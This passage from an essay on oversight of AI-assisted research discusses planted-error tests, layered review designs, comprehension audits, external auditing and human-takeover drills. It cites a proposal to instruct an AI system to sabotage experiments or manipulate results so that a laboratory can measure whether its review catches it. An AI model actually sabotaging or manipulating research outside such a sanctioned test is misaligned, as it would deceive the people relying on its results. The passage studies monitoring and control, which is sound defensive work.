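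Planted errors may also differ from the errors researchers make. Litvak had to replace an early set because the models found nearly all of them, so the final score depended partly on how hard Litvak made the errors. If AI writes the planted errors, it may leave out the kinds it cannot recognize, which are the ones a laboratory most needs to test for. Nobody can plant an unforeseen interaction, so the tests are least informative about the accidents that worried Perrow.

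A laboratory can test the whole review process as well as the individual reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results, and measuring how often the laboratory catches it. It rates the feasibility as low to moderate because the laboratory would need a safe copy of its real working environment.

Planted errors could also keep people alert. If the laboratory planted a flaw in one of every 50 changes that reached the person in the example, they would see a planted flaw every five working days and a real one about every 17. Before using a change, the laboratory would have to remove any planted flaw the person had missed.

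### Four ways to arrange the checks

If 1 in 48 flaws getting through is still too many, the laboratory could add safeguards that each protect against a different failure. It could use different models, give its reviewers separate information, make someone responsible for the result, or keep people in practice so that they can step in.

| Design | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Varied models | Errors that only one model tends to miss | Errors that all the models miss |
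| Separate information | Mistakes that reviewers copy from the author or each other | Errors in a source they all still use |
| Named responsibility | Tasks that everyone leaves to someone else | Flaws the responsible person cannot recognize |
| Practiced human reserves | AI breakdowns and errors that every model misses | Emergencies that keep all the people busy at once |

If using different models cut the shared part of the AI reviewers' misses from half to a fifth, 1 flaw in 95 would get through instead of 1 in 48. If the person also returned to a 10% miss rate, about 1 in 380 would get through. The second reviewer should be the one that finds most of what the first misses, even if another scores higher. In Litvak's test, a commercial reviewing service called Refine.ink found 57 errors, fewer than several general models did, but it found more of the errors the best model missed than any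 other system did. It cost about $50 a paper.

The evidence on whether separate information helps reviewers is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in programs, documents and presentation scripts. On a measure that combines errors found and false alarms, a second AI review scored 28.6% in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the work, and 21.7% in the same session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh one. Hiding the author's reasoning therefore seems to help less than an independent double check in a hospital is supposed to.

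Giving a reviewer new evidence seems to help more. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer that had to fetch and read the papers an article cited. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no advantage in machine learning, where the other models seemed to have learned the literature in training. With the same instructions, a Claude model found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading and 91% when it could also run code and use other tools. A laboratory could also keep the person's judgment independent of the AI reviews by having the person record it before seeing them.

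For named responsibility, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't explain an important part, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on it. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers in general don't know. If a team can't explain a quarter of its work, nine random audits have at least a 90% chance of finding some of that work. If it can't explain 5%, the auditors would need 45 audits for the same chance.

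No leading laboratory has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated systems more carefully, which agrees with Cymek's results on individual feedback. But under their proposal, a team passes if at least one member can answer each question, so that no single person takes the blame. This could again lead everyone to leave the task to someone else. A laboratory could keep this rule but name one person who must make sure that somebody can answer each question, as in the teams of Claude agents with a safety lead.

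The same audits would help maintain a human reserve. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert leaves, the remaining team should get about two months to relearn any important system before changing it further. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' code. Rotation could also spread knowledge of neighboring jobs, as it did on the carriers.

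Outside auditing can add reviewers who are not under the laboratory's pressure to release a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for such auditors to examine a company's confidential records and decision-making as well as its models. They describe four levels of audit and consider the two most thorough not yet feasible. But auditors who use the laboratory's own model to read its records may miss the same errors as the laboratory.

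A drill could show whether the staff could take over from the AI in an emergency, which auditors and rotation would not. The laboratory could switch off the agents for a day and ask people to diagnose a failed training run, as aircraft carriers drill with simulated casualties.
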